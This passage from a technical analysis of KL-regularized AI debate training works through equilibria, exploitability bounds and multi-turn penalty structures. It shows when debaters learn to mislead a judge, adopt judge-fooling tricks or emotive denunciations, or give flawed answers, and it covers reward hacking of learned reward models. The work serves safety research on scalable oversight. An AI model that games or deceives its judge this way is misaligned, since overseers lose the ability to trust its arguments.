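As τ approaches zero, the debaters' policies converge to an equilibrium of the base game. If the base game has several equilibria, the policies converge to the one nearest the reference policies, measured by the two debaters' total KL divergence.

To see why, let (a, b) be any equilibrium of the base game, and let (a_τ, b_τ) be the equilibrium of the penalized game, with the same τ for both debaters. In the zero-sum form, A cannot gain by switching from a_τ to a, and B cannot gain by switching from b_τ to b. Therefore

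Z_A(a, b_τ) ≤ Z_A(a_τ, b_τ) ≤ Z_A(a_τ, b)

Writing out the first and last terms and rearranging gives

τ [KL(a_τ ‖ ρ_A) + KL(b_τ ‖ ρ_B)] ≤ τ [KL(a ‖ ρ_A) + KL(b ‖ ρ_B)] + u(a_τ, b) - u(a, b_τ)

Since a and b are both min-max strategies, u(a_τ, b) is at most v, the value of the base game, and u(a, b_τ) is at least v. The difference at the end is therefore zero or negative, and we can drop it. So at every τ, the penalized equilibrium is at least as close to the references as any equilibrium of the base game. As τ goes to zero, the penalized equilibrium approaches the base-game equilibrium nearest to the references, because no other base-game equilibrium satisfies the inequality.

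The slick-and-careful game, with the same references as before, behaves like this:

| τ | A is slick | B writes a detailed critique |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 23% | 40% |
| 0.01 | 4% | 33% |
| 0.001 | 0.3% | 26% |
| Limit | 0% | 25% |

Under its reference policy, B writes detailed critiques 10% of the time, and the closest equilibrium probability is 25%. In the limit, B therefore writes them 25% of the time, which is just enough to keep A careful.

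McKelvey and Palfrey had already found that, as the noise disappears, the logit equilibrium singles out one Nash equilibrium in almost every game. *Sample-based Approximation of Nash in Large Many-Player Games via Gradient Descent* (2021) describes this as following a path that starts from uniformly random play at infinite τ. In general games the path can double back, so following it can mean raising τ for a while. A zero-sum game has only one equilibrium at each τ, so its path never doubles back.

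The worrying case for honesty is a tie, where the judge can't tell honest from misleading statements and honesty gains nothing. Then exp(0/τ) = 1 at every τ, so both debaters stay at the reference policy's 20% honesty however small the penalty is. The base game also has a fully honest equilibrium with the same payoff, but the penalty selects the reference policy's mix instead. A near tie is almost as bad in practice. If honesty gains 0.001, the debaters approach full honesty as τ goes to zero, but reaching 95% requires τ = 0.00023.

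The reference can also break a tie in favour of the truth. In *The Consensus Game*, Jacob, Shen and colleagues (2023) have a language model play two cooperating roles. The generator receives a random label, "correct" or "incorrect", and picks an answer from a list. The discriminator sees only the answer and guesses the label, and both score 1 if the guess is right. If the question is where Barack Obama was born, the two can score perfectly by using Honolulu for "correct" and Nairobi for "incorrect", or by doing the reverse.

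The payoffs don't favour the truth, so Jacob and colleagues penalize both roles for moving away from the language model's initial probabilities. With this method, a 7-billion-parameter model outperformed a 65-billion-parameter model using standard methods on several question-answering benchmarks. The uniqueness proof doesn't cover this game, because the players have the same payoffs. The reference still acts as a tiebreaker, which helps when the starting model already leans towards correct answers. A reference that misleads 80% of the time would instead tend to break ties in favour of wrong answers.

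### Towards random text or towards the starting model

A KL penalty has two parts, which *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* separates in a lemma:

-τ KL(π ‖ ρ) = τ H(π) + τ × sum of π(y) ln ρ(y)

The first part is an entropy bonus, and the second rewards replies that the reference model is likely to give. In the honesty example, the second part is -1.61τ for an honest reply and -0.22τ for a misleading one, so an honest reply gets 1.39τ less. At τ = 0.05 this difference is 0.07, which cancels most of the 0.1 that the judge gives for honesty. At τ = 0.072 it cancels all of it, and the debaters are honest half the time.

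With an entropy bonus alone, there is no handicap:

| τ | Honest share with KL penalty | Honest share with entropy bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.9998 | 0.99995 |
| 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.88 |
| 0.2 | 0.29 | 0.62 |
| Very large | 0.20 | 0.50 |

The entropy bonus looks better for honesty than the KL penalty here only because the example has one reply of each kind. An entropy bonus favours whichever kind of reply is more numerous. If four of every five available replies were misleading, the entropy column would match the KL column.

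With real text, most possible replies are gibberish. There are about e^1082 possible replies of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. Suppose, generously, that e^200 of them make sense, and that a sensible reply always wins while gibberish always loses. The odds of a sensible reply under the best response are then exp(200 + 1/τ - 1082), so most replies are gibberish unless τ is below about 0.0011. At τ = 0.01, a debater at equilibrium would produce almost only random tokens and lose nearly every debate against a sensible opponent. Training might stop long before reaching this equilibrium, but the entropy bonus pushes the debater towards it.

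A KL penalty towards a reference language model avoids this because the reference gives gibberish hardly any probability. But the penalty also preserves arbitrary differences in the probabilities the reference gives to arguments. If two honest arguments do equally well with the judge, and the reference makes one of them nine times as often as the other, the trained debater will also make it nine times as often, whatever the value of τ.

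The order of the two policies in the divergence also matters. The usual penalty, KL(π ‖ ρ), averages over the trained policy's replies. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, show that KL(ρ ‖ π), which averages over the reference's replies, leads to a different family of optimal policies. In the honesty example, both give an honest share of about 0.65 at τ = 0.05, but at τ = 0.01 the usual penalty gives 0.9998 and the swapped one gives 0.92. The usual divergence is 1.61 nats for a policy that never gives misleading replies, whereas the swapped one grows without limit as the share of misleading replies approaches zero, because the reference gives them 80% of the time.

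## How far from honest play can the penalties move the equilibrium?

If the coefficient is small and the reference policy makes good arguments reasonably often, penalties only slightly reduce a debater's verdict score at the equilibrium of a one-shot debate. They can still change its behaviour a great deal, because many such changes barely affect the verdict. Some of these changes are improvements. If the judge is easy to fool, debaters without a penalty will learn to fool it, and a penalty may keep them closer to honest argument.

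### What a debater could gain by switching

Exploitability measures how far a pair of strategies is from an equilibrium of the base game. It is the total that the two debaters could gain from the judge if each switched to its best reply against the other's current strategy:

exploitability = max over s of u(s, π_B) - min over s of u(π_A, s)

It is zero at an equilibrium of the base game, positive everywhere else, and never more than 1.

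Now let π_A and π_B be the equilibrium strategies of the penalized game. A cannot raise its total reward by switching to any other strategy s, so

u(s, π_B) - τ KL(s ‖ ρ_A) ≤ u(π_A, π_B) - τ KL(π_A ‖ ρ_A)

Moving the penalties to one side gives

u(s, π_B) - u(π_A, π_B) ≤ τ [KL(s ‖ ρ_A) - KL(π_A ‖ ρ_A)] ≤ τ KL(s ‖ ρ_A)

The left side is what A would gain from the judge by switching to s. It is at most τ times the divergence of s from the reference. The same holds for B, and adding the bounds for each debater's best reply gives a bound on exploitability.

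If the reference is uniform over n options, every strategy is within ln n nats of it, so neither debater can gain more than τ ln n. With ten options and τ = 0.01, that limit is 0.023. *The Harder Path* (Fiegel, Menard and colleagues, 2025) gives the total for both sides as τ(ln n_A + ln n_B).

The argument doesn't assume that the debaters' interests are opposed. *Approximating Nash Equilibria in Normal-Form Games via Stochastic Optimization* (Gemp, Marris and Piliouras, 2023) proves the same bound for entropy bonuses in general-sum games with any number of players, plus a term that grows as play moves away from the exact penalized equilibrium. *Convex Markov Games* (Gemp, Haupt and colleagues, 2025) extends the bound to games that move between states, where n becomes the number of state-option pairs.

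This bound uses the divergence of the strategy a debater might switch to. It is easy to substitute the divergence of the strategy the debater actually plays, which trainers routinely log. An intermediate step in the proof by Fiegel and colleagues uses this second divergence and fails in general, although their final bound is correct.

The earlier example, in which honesty always gains 0.1, shows the difference. With a uniform reference and τ = 0.2, each debater is honest 62% of the time and has moved only 0.030 nats from the reference. Multiplying that distance by τ gives 0.006, but each debater would gain 0.038, about six times as much, by always being honest. The correct bound on this gain is 0.2 ln 2, or 0.139.

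A trainer can also use the bound to choose the coefficient τ. To keep exploitability below 0.05 with ten options on each side, τ can be as large as 0.05/(2 ln 10), or about 0.011. Cen and colleagues use a formula that gives a quarter of this, 0.0027, partly to leave room for training that stops short of the exact equilibrium.

### Counting arguments instead of texts

The bound works well for games with few options, but for text it can be too loose to be useful. Suppose a debater's best reply is one particular critique of 100 tokens, and the reference model gives each token a probability of about one in seven, or 2 nats per token. A policy that always writes this critique is 200 nats from the reference. At τ = 0.05 the bound is therefore 10, although no debater can gain more than 1 from the judge.

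However, a debater rarely needs one exact text. If a proof has an error in its fourth step, thousands of differently worded critiques would point it out equally well. Let S be the set of adequate honest arguments, meaning those to which the judge gives a good share of the verdict against the opponent's equilibrium strategy. Let ρ(S) be the probability that a sample from the reference model is in S.

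Now consider a strategy that makes only adequate arguments, in the same proportions as the reference does. It gives each one a probability of ρ(y)/ρ(S), which is 1/ρ(S) times its probability under the reference. The logarithm of the ratio is therefore the same for every argument in the set, and

KL(s ‖ ρ) = ln[1/ρ(S)]

If one reference sample in 10,000 is adequate, this is 9.2 nats, and the debater would gain at most 9.2τ by switching to adequate honest arguments. So if such arguments would win a share a of the verdict, the debater gets at least a - 9.2τ at equilibrium, whatever it writes.

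| What the debater might switch to | Nats from the reference | Bound at τ = 0.05 | Bound at τ = 0.01 | Bound at τ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The best of ten equally likely options | 2.3 | 0.12 | 0.023 | 0.002 |
| Adequate arguments, one sample in 10,000 | 9.2 | 0.46 | 0.092 | 0.009 |
| Adequate arguments, one sample in a million | 13.8 | 0.69 | 0.138 | 0.014 |
| One particular text of 100 tokens | 200 | 10 | 2 | 0.2 |

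The true loss can come fairly close to the bound. Suppose one in 10,000 of the starting model's arguments is adequate, and an adequate argument earns 0.37 more than any other. At τ = 0.05, the odds of the debater making an adequate argument are 0.0001 × exp(0.37/0.05), or about 0.16. It therefore makes one only 14% of the time and loses 0.32 in expected verdict reward, against a bound of 0.46. So a coefficient of 0.05 can be far too high for a question on which the starting model seldom argues well.

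A developer could estimate ρ(S) by sampling the reference model many times and grading the results. The estimate can be rough, because a tenfold error changes the bound by only 2.3τ. Grading is harder, because people use debate for questions whose answers they cannot easily check. The developer could start with questions that have known answers, but ρ(S) is probably smaller on harder ones. If an adequate argument takes 50 steps, and the reference model gets each step right 80% of the time given the steps before it, then ρ(S) is about one in 70,000, and ln(1/ρ(S)) is 11.2 nats. With 100 steps, ln(1/ρ(S)) is 22.3 nats.

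The set S limits what a debater loses by failing to argue honestly, but not exploitability, because the best reply might be a rare trick outside S.

### A reference that is already hard to exploit

With a very large coefficient, both debaters stay close to the reference, so the result is about as exploitable as the reference. Kubicek, Lisý and Sandholm (2026) express this as a bound in *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games*. They wanted a game-playing program to train further during a game without making an already good strategy worse.

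Their argument carries over to debate in three steps. First, neither debater can gain by going back to its reference policy, where it would pay no penalty:

u(π_A, π_B) - τ KL(π_A ‖ ρ_A) ≥ u(ρ_A, π_B)

1 - u(π_A, π_B) - τ KL(π_B ‖ ρ_B) ≥ 1 - u(π_A, ρ_B)

Adding these and rearranging gives

τ [KL(π_A ‖ ρ_A) + KL(π_B ‖ ρ_B)] ≤ u(π_A, ρ_B) - u(ρ_A, π_B) ≤ ε

where ε is the exploitability of the pair of reference policies. The two debaters therefore move at most ε/τ nats from their references in total.

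Second, Pinsker's inequality converts a small divergence into a small difference in probabilities. If you add up the absolute differences between two policies' probabilities, the total is at most the square root of twice the KL divergence. Third, small differences in probabilities can change the verdict only slightly. Putting the steps together, Kubicek and colleagues get

exploitability ≤ ε + M √(4ε/τ)

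where M is the largest payoff in absolute terms. With a half subtracted from every verdict, as before, M is one half in debate and the bound becomes ε + √(ε/τ).

The bound requires a zero-sum game, a fixed reference policy, the same penalty coefficient for both debaters, and play at the exact penalized equilibrium. A one-shot debate meets the first condition because it is strategically zero-sum, and the trainer can keep the reference fixed and give both debaters the same coefficient.

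With realistic numbers, though, the bound is weak. In their tests on one-shot games, Kubicek and colleagues used starting strategies with exploitability below 0.02 and a coefficient τ of 0.2. For a debate with the same numbers, the bound is 0.02 + √0.1, or 0.34. Lowering it to 0.1 would require a τ of about 3.1. At that coefficient, even an argument that raised a debater's winning chance from one half to certainty would become only 1.17 times as likely relative to the alternatives, so the debater would learn almost nothing. A starting strategy with an exploitability of 0.0001 would give a bound of 0.022 at τ = 0.2, but a language model that has never trained on debate is unlikely to be that hard to exploit.

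An equilibrium is a safe reference because its ε is zero, which makes the bound zero at every τ. *Steering Equilibrium Selection in Regularized Self-Play via the Reference Policy* (Leal, 2026) tested fixed references that were equilibria and ones that were not, in small games whose equilibria can be computed exactly. When the reference was an equilibrium, the median exploitability after training was 0.00000001. When it was not, exploitability was between 0.08 and 0.25.

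The second result comes from Kuhn poker, a three-card game in which players win or lose one or two chips. Lowering the coefficient from 2.0 to 0.35 reduced exploitability from 0.25 to 0.085, which is consistent with the small-coefficient bound. At a coefficient of 0.25, training became unstable and exploitability rose to 0.195. In practice, a trainer may be unable to lower the coefficient far enough to make exploitability negligible.

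### Small differences in score, large differences in behaviour

Exploitability measures distance in payoff, but people who want honest debaters care at least as much about what the debaters write. Fiegel and colleagues prove that two pairs of strategies with nearly the same probabilities have nearly the same exploitability. If 5% of a debater's probability moves from some replies to others, the absolute differences add up to 0.1, and exploitability changes by at most 0.1. The converse doesn't hold, because two pairs with the same exploitability can behave completely differently.

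Near ties are the simplest case. In the honesty example with a reference that is honest 20% of the time, let the gain from honesty vary while τ stays at 0.05:

| Gain from honesty | Honest share at equilibrium | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 20% | 0.002 |
| 0.01 | 23% | 0.015 |
| 0.1 | 65% | 0.070 |
| 0.3 | 99% | 0.006 |

The debaters in the first row have the lowest exploitability but mislead the judge in four debates out of five. Doing so loses them almost nothing, because this judge hardly rewards honesty. A developer who looked only at exploitability would prefer them to the debaters in the third row, who are honest three times as often.

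Leal gives an example with exact ties from Kuhn poker. In one family of equilibria, a first player holding the lowest card may bluff with any probability from zero to one third, provided it adjusts the rest of its strategy to match. Leal steered play to nine bluffing rates by changing the reference. Across those rates, the player's score against the best possible opponent differed by at most 0.00014, but its score against an opponent who folded too often rose with the bluffing rate. In debate, two strategies could likewise tie against a strong critic while one did far better against a weak critic, and exploitability would not distinguish them.

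The penalty itself breaks such ties, but only weakly when τ is small. By the earlier best-response calculation, a debater who plays π instead of its best response π* loses exactly τ KL(π ‖ π*) of its total reward. *Regularized Gradient Descent Ascent for Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games* (Zeng, Doan and Romberg, 2022) proves a similar result for games with many states, where the loss is at least a constant multiple of τ times the squared distance between the strategies.

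In the third row of the table, the equilibrium honest share is 65%. A debater whose total reward is within 0.01 of the best available could be anywhere within 0.2 nats of its best response, so its honest share could be as low as 34% or as high as 92%. Measuring the reward precisely enough to rule these out would take many debates. If each debate ends in a win or a loss, estimating a win rate near one half with a standard error of 0.01 takes 2,500 debates.

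### When the judge can be fooled

So far honest arguments have done at least as well with the judge as misleading ones. Now suppose a trick, perhaps an odd phrase or a fake citation format, fools the judge and wins 90% of the time against an honest argument. If both debaters argue honestly, or both use the trick, each wins half the time. Using the trick then raises a debater's chance of winning by 0.4 whatever the opponent does, so the only equilibrium of the base game is for both to use it, and moving away from that equilibrium is an improvement.

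Say the reference model makes honest arguments half the time and uses the trick one time in a million. The odds of the trick against honest argument are

(0.000001/0.5) × exp(0.4/τ)

The debater is more likely to use the trick than an honest argument when 0.4/τ exceeds ln 500,000, or about 13.1; that is, when τ is below about 0.03. The change is abrupt: as a share of tricks and honest arguments combined, the trick rises from 0.6% at τ = 0.05 to 4% at 0.04, 55% at 0.03 and 99.9% at 0.02.

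At τ = 0.05, the debaters almost never use the trick that fools the judge, so their strategies are highly exploitable, and each would gain nearly 0.4 by switching to it. Low exploitability is desirable only when the judge rewards honesty.

The same calculation works for any pair of strategies. A rare strategy prevails over a common one when

gain / ln(reference probability of the common one / reference probability of the rare one) > τ

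The denominator is the log-rarity, the number of nats by which the strategy is rarer than its rival. Switching entirely from the common strategy to the rare one raises a debater's penalty by τ for each of these nats, so the switch is worthwhile only if the debater gains at least that much from the judge's verdict.

The same test applies to honest arguments. If the model usually misleads, a penalty strong enough to suppress the trick may also suppress honest arguments. Suppose the reference model misleads 80% of the time, argues honestly 20% of the time, and uses the trick one time in a million. An honest argument gains 0.1 more than a misleading one, and the trick gains 0.4 more than an honest argument.

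| τ | Misleading | Honest | Trick |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 71% | 29% | under 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 60% | 40% | under 0.1% |
| 0.05 | 35% | 64% | 1% |
| 0.04 | 23% | 70% | 8% |
| 0.03 | 3% | 24% | 73% |
| 0.02 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | over 99.9% |

Honest arguments are the most common kind when τ is between 0.033 and 0.072. Above that range, misleading arguments are more common than honest ones, and below it, the trick is. The honest share doesn't rise above about 70% at any τ. A trainer who kept lowering τ to get closer to the base game would see honesty improve and then collapse.

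Such a range does not always exist. As τ falls from a high value, the first strategy to overtake the common misleading reply is the one with the largest gain per nat of log-rarity, both measured relative to that reply. Here honesty overtakes it first, because honesty gains 0.1 for 1.4 nats, or 0.072 per nat, while the trick gains 0.5 for 13.6 nats, or 0.037 per nat.

On a harder question, suppose only one in 10,000 of the model's replies is an adequate honest argument and almost all the others are misleading. Honesty then gains only 0.1 for 9.2 nats of KL, or 0.011 per nat. As the penalty coefficient falls, the trick takes over first, and honest arguments stay below 0.1% of replies at every coefficient. Honest arguments would take over first only if the judge rewarded them with a gain of more than one third. The KL penalty therefore helps only if sound arguments gain more per nat than deceptive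 ones.

Debate has some protection that other kinds of training lack, because a verdict cannot exceed 1. The best reply scores at most 1 more than the worst, so a debater at equilibrium uses any kind of reply at most e^(1/τ) times as often as the reference does. At τ = 0.2 that limit is 148 times, so a trick that the reference uses once in a million replies stays below 0.015% of the debater's replies. At τ = 0.05 the limit is 485 million times, which is too high to constrain the same trick.

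*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies ordinary RLHF without such a ceiling and treats the learned reward as real quality plus error. If the error is heavy-tailed, so that enormous errors are not exponentially rare, some policies earn arbitrarily high reward with almost no divergence from the reference policy and no improvement in quality.

Suppose the reference model produces a text scoring above t with probability 1/t². A policy that raises this probability to 10/t gets at least 10 in average reward from those texts. Its divergence from the reference model is about 0.08 nats for t = 1,000 and 0.00015 nats for t = 1,000,000. The gain per nat has no upper limit, so no coefficient is high enough to remove the incentive. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents this, and a judge's verdict is bounded.

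Kwa and colleagues also searched for texts that would fool a real reward model, the 7-billion-parameter Starling. The best text they found scored well, but Llama 2, the reference model, gave it a log-probability of about -1,340. A policy that used this text 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from Llama 2 and raise the average reward by 0.026, or only 0.002 per nat. At the same divergence, a policy could instead always give replies that score in the top 1 in 630,000 of Llama 2's own, which Kwa and colleagues say would earn far more reward.

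That result is reassuring about one strange string, but a developer would need to know the combined probability of all the texts that fool the judge in a similar way, just as the set S includes every adequate argument. A million such texts, each with a probability of one in a trillion, have a combined probability of one in a million.

Some deceptive styles are not unusual for a language model, including the emotive denunciations of correct solutions that the critic mentioned at the start used to win. If the reference writes this way 1% of the time, the log-rarity is 4.6 nats, and at τ = 0.05 the style takes over once it raises the debater's payoff by 0.23. A text like the one Kwa and colleagues found could never take over at that coefficient, even if it won every debate.

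## What changes when the debate has several turns?

The own-penalty and zero-sum forms of the game are equivalent in one-shot debates, but they can have different equilibria when debaters take turns. Each debater's messages determine what the other has to reply to, and sometimes the only good reply is one that the reference policy hardly ever writes. In the zero-sum form, a debater earns a credit for putting its opponent in that position, and the credit can be large enough to make a flawed answer more attractive than a sound one.

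### Penalties that depend on the opponent

In the main protocol of Kenton and colleagues, debater A writes a solution to a mathematics problem. Debater B reads it and writes a critique, and the judge then votes. B's strategy is therefore a rule for replying to every solution A might write. A longer version of the protocol adds a rebuttal from A.

Call the transcript at the moment a debater speaks a position, h. B's expected KL penalty over the whole debate is

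C_B = τ × sum over B's positions h of P(h) × KL(π_B(·|h) ‖ ρ_B(·|h))

where P(h) is the probability that the debate reaches h. A trainer who charges the penalty token by token, on debates sampled from the current policies, is estimating this sum. But P(h) is the product of the probabilities of all the earlier messages, and A wrote some of them.

Say B moves 1.24 nats from its reference when A's answer is flawed, and stays at the reference when the answer is sound. At τ = 0.2, B expects to pay 0.025 if A's answers are flawed 10% of the time, and 0.25 if they are always flawed. B's strategy is the same in both cases, so the penalty is no longer separable. (A penalty on rebuttal length depends on the opponent in the same way, since a detailed critique calls for a longer reply.)

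The one-shot proof compared two strategies for A, π and π', and the credit for B's penalty cancelled because it was the same for both. Now the comparison leaves a remainder:

C_B(π, π_B) - C_B(π', π_B)

A ignores this remainder in the own-penalty form but receives it as reward in the zero-sum form. If the zero-sum debate includes a rebuttal from A, B also gains reward from critiques that force A into unusual replies, whether or not the critiques are correct.

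### The rare critique

Suppose A can give either a sound answer or a flawed one. The sound answer wins 80% of the time whatever B writes. The flawed answer wins 10% of the time if B makes one particular critique that exposes the flaw, and 95% of the time otherwise. B's reference policy makes that critique 1% of the time. For simplicity, A has no penalty of its own for now.

Backward induction solves a game like this. One first finds the follower's best response to each thing the leader could do, then finds the leader's best choice given those responses (Murphy, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning*).

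After a sound answer, every critique does equally well, so B stays at its reference and pays nothing. After a flawed answer, B gets 0.9 with the exposing critique and 0.05 with any other. The gain is 0.85, and by the earlier best-response formula the odds that B exposes the flaw are

(0.01/0.99) × exp(0.85/τ)

If p is the resulting probability, A's flawed answer earns 0.95 - 0.85p from the judge. In the zero-sum form, A also collects B's penalty:

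| τ | B exposes the flaw | Flawed answer, own-penalty form | Credit for B's penalty | Flawed answer, zero-sum form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 98% | 0.117 | 0.442 | 0.559 |
| 0.15 | 74% | 0.317 | 0.430 | 0.747 |
| 0.2 | 41% | 0.598 | 0.247 | 0.845 |
| 0.3 | 15% | 0.825 | 0.080 | 0.905 |
| 0.5 | 5% | 0.905 | 0.023 | 0.928 |

A sound answer is worth 0.8 in both forms. In the own-penalty form, A switches to the flawed answer when τ rises above 0.28, because B then exposes the flaw less than 17.6% (0.15/0.85) of the time. In the zero-sum form, A switches at τ = 0.17. So at τ = 0.2, A gives the flawed answer only in the zero-sum form.

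When A switches to flawed answers in the zero-sum form, B still exposes 59% of them, and a flawed answer's average share of the verdict is only 0.45. A accepts 0.35 less from the judge because it is credited with B's penalty, which makes up the difference. Restoring the zero-sum structure can therefore make honesty more fragile. Whether it does depends on which answers move B further from its reference, since those earn A more credit. If B needed stranger arguments to attack sound answers than flawed ones, the credit would favour sound answers.

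The bound on what a debater could gain by switching strategy changes in the same way. In the own-penalty form, A can gain at most τ times the better strategy's divergence, summed over A's turns in the debates that strategy would lead to. In the zero-sum form, A may also be accepting worse verdicts to increase B's penalty, so the bound grows by B's penalty at equilibrium. At τ = 0.2, A could gain 0.202 from the judge by going back to the sound answer, and B's penalty is 0.247.

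### Rarer critiques and empty threats

The threshold falls as the exposing critique gets rarer. If the reference makes it with probability ε, the own-penalty threshold is

τ = 0.85 / ln[(3/14) × (1 - ε)/ε]

In the zero-sum form, the threshold is the τ that solves

ε = (exp(0.15/τ) - 1) / (exp(0.85/τ) - 1)

| How often the reference makes the critique | Threshold, own-penalty form | Threshold, zero-sum form |
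|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.29 | 0.69 |
| 1% | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| 0.1% | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| 0.01% | 0.11 | 0.077 |
| One in a million | 0.069 | 0.051 |

If the reference makes the critique more than 17.6% of the time, A prefers the sound answer at every τ in both forms, because even an untrained critic deters flawed answers. For obscure flaws, τ has to be small. In the last row, with τ just above 0.051, A gives flawed answers even though B refutes 95% of them and A's share of the verdict is 0.14. A does this because it is credited with B's divergence penalty, and B diverges by about 12.9 nats on average for each flawed answer.

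As with adequate honest arguments in the previous section, ε should count every critique that exposes the flaw, however B words it. A trainer can also raise ε without changing τ by changing the prompt, because the reference policy depends on it. Kenton and colleagues tried two prompts, instructing the critic either to confirm correct solutions and object only to material flaws, or to present the strongest evidence against the solution. If the trainer gives the reference model the same prompt as the critic, a prompt that makes probing criticism more common also lowers the KL penalty for it.

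Now suppose A's reward includes a KL penalty for departing from a reference policy that gives each answer half the time. A then mixes between the two answers rather than always giving the same one. At τ = 0.2 for both debaters, A gives the flawed answer 27% of the time in the own-penalty form and 56% of the time in the zero-sum form.

A's penalty also rules out empty threats. Murphy notes, as a limitation of Nash equilibrium, that it doesn't specify how players respond to moves that never happen. In the own-penalty form at τ = 0.5, again with no penalty on A, A will always answer soundly if B's strategy is to expose every flawed answer. B then never has to make the rare critique and never incurs the penalty for it, so neither debater can gain by switching, and the pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium. But B's threat isn't credible, because if A did give a flawed answer, B would do best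 to expose it only 5% of the time.

When A's reward includes a KL penalty, A gives every answer its reference can give with nonzero probability. B's replies to all of these answers therefore affect B's reward, and each position has only one best response. So if the debaters alternate and see everything the other has written, the own-penalty form has a single equilibrium, which backward induction finds. The argument can fail if both debaters write at once in some round, because the rewards they expect from the rest of the debate don't add up to a constant.

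### Two ways to repair the structure

Game theorists have used the zero-sum credit deliberately. Perolat, Munos and colleagues (2020), in *From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games*, studied games such as poker, in which players move in turn without seeing everything. They wanted learning to settle down where it would otherwise go round in circles. Whenever a player acts, their reward transformation subtracts

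η × ln[π(a|x)/μ(a|x)]

from that player's reward and adds it to the opponent's. Here a is the action, x is what the player knows at that point, μ is the reference policy, and η plays the part of τ.

Whatever the reference, the transformed game is still zero-sum, so it has a value and strategies that guarantee it, although both now depend on the penalties. Perolat and colleagues also show that it has exactly one equilibrium for each positive η. This equilibrium differs from that of the original game, which they accept because they have a method for returning to the original equilibrium afterwards. A debate trainer who keeps the coefficient and the reference fixed stays at the shifted equilibrium, and in the rare-critique example the shift changes the answer from sound to flawed.

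Their other transformation leaves the opponent's reward alone. It divides each player's penalty by the probability that everyone else's moves would lead to the current position. Write P(h) as P_A(h) × P_B(h), the contributions of the two debaters' messages. The division removes P_A(h) from B's expected penalty and leaves

τ × sum over B's positions h of P_B(h) × KL(π_B(·|h) ‖ ρ_B(·|h))

Dividing B's penalty for each reply by the probability of A's message makes the expected penalty depend only on B's strategy. The penalty is then separable again, so the zero-sum and non-zero-sum forms have the same equilibria. However, the division also increases B's penalty for replying to unusual messages. If A's answers are flawed 10% of the time, it multiplies B's penalty after a flawed answer by ten. Perolat and colleagues note that the zero-sum version is better suited to learning from samples because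 it avoids this division. The division is impractical for text, because if A writes a particular 100-token message with probability e^-200, the trainer would have to multiply B's penalty for replying to it by e^200.

Some multi-turn training doesn't have this problem. In *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, Lang, Calandriello and colleagues (2024) train a language model to hold whole conversations, for example as a teacher helping a student learn a topic. A preference model compares two finished conversations, each held by a different policy. The reward has the same zero-sum form, with KL penalties, that Munos and colleagues use for single replies.

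The divergence in that reward compares distributions over entire conversations. Lang and colleagues prove that it equals the expected sum of the divergences at the individual turns, and that the regularized game has a unique equilibrium. The formula has the same form as the one for debate, but here the penalty is separable, because each policy has its own conversation with a student whose behaviour is fixed, and so neither policy can change the positions the other has to answer.

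Debate could use this arrangement if each debater defended its answer against a frozen critic and the judge compared the two transcripts. The own-penalty and zero-sum forms would then agree. But the critic would no longer learn to find flaws, and that learning is much of the reason for having a debate.

### Regularizing a whole plan or each turn

Any game with turns can be rewritten as a one-shot game in which each player chooses a complete plan at the start. B's plan lists one reply for each answer A might give. The one-shot results, including the formula for the quantal response equilibrium, then apply to plans. Applying the formula separately at each decision point instead gives what McKelvey and Palfrey call an agent quantal response equilibrium. Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning*, note that the two equilibria generally differ.

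In the rare-critique example, turn-level and plan-level penalties give very different results. Suppose A's answers are flawed 10% of the time and τ is 0.2. With a turn-level penalty, B sees that the answer is flawed before weighing a gain of 0.85 against the penalty, and it exposes the flaw 41% of the time. With a plan-level penalty, the penalty applies to including the critique in B's plan, whether or not A's answer turns out to be flawed. Because the critique is useful in only one debate in ten, its expected gain falls to 0.085, and B exposes the flaw just 1.5% of the time.

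A can exploit this. With no penalty on A, the plan-level equilibrium has A giving flawed answers often enough that B exposes 17.6% of them, which leaves A indifferent between the two answers:

| τ | A's answer is flawed, plan level | A's answer is flawed, turn level |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 18% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 36% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 72% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 100% | 100% |

The turn-level column applies to the own-penalty form, and the plan-level column applies to both forms because a penalty on B's plan depends only on B.

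Dividing by the opponent's probability, as Perolat and colleagues do, leads to this same plan-level equilibrium. Sokota and colleagues compute plan-level equilibria with dilated entropy, which weights the entropy at each decision point by the probability that the player's own earlier moves lead there. Dividing by the opponent's probability leaves these same weights.

Turn-level equilibrium is the better model of debate training, because trainers apply the penalty to the replies a debater actually writes. A plan-level penalty would also train B to be a poor critic. When A's answers are spread over very many wordings, each wording is so rare that B has almost no reason to prepare a reply to it, and B's plan therefore stays close to the reference.

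### In the reward or in the loss

So far we have treated a debater's KL penalty as part of its reward. Many training programs instead put the KL term in the loss, the quantity that each training step reduces. *EMA Policy Gradient* (Zhang and Ba, 2026) compares the two practices. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained on human feedback, had the penalty in its reward. GRPO, the algorithm DeepSeek used to train its R1 reasoning model, adds a penalty for each token to the loss.

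The choice looks like a programming detail, but it changes what the model learns to avoid. Let r_t be the log-ratio between the trained policy and the reference at token t, out of T tokens. When a training step adjusts the probability of token t, the penalty that counts against that token is

- in the reward: r_t + r_(t+1) + ... + r_T
- in the loss: r_t

A KL penalty in the reward penalizes each token for all the divergence from that token onward, while a penalty in the loss penalizes it only for its own. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, say the loss version produces only a partial gradient of the divergence because it ignores a token's effect on later ones. Adding the later log-ratios restores the full gradient.

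In a debate, the later tokens may belong to a rebuttal. Suppose A can give either a simple answer or an intricate one. The simple answer wins 70% of the time and needs only an ordinary rebuttal. The intricate answer wins 90% of the time if A defends it with a rebuttal that the reference writes 1% of the time, and 30% of the time otherwise. At τ = 0.1, A writes the rare rebuttal in 80% of the debates where it gives the intricate answer. The intricate answer therefore wins 78% of the time, but A incurs an average penalty of 0.32 for defending it.

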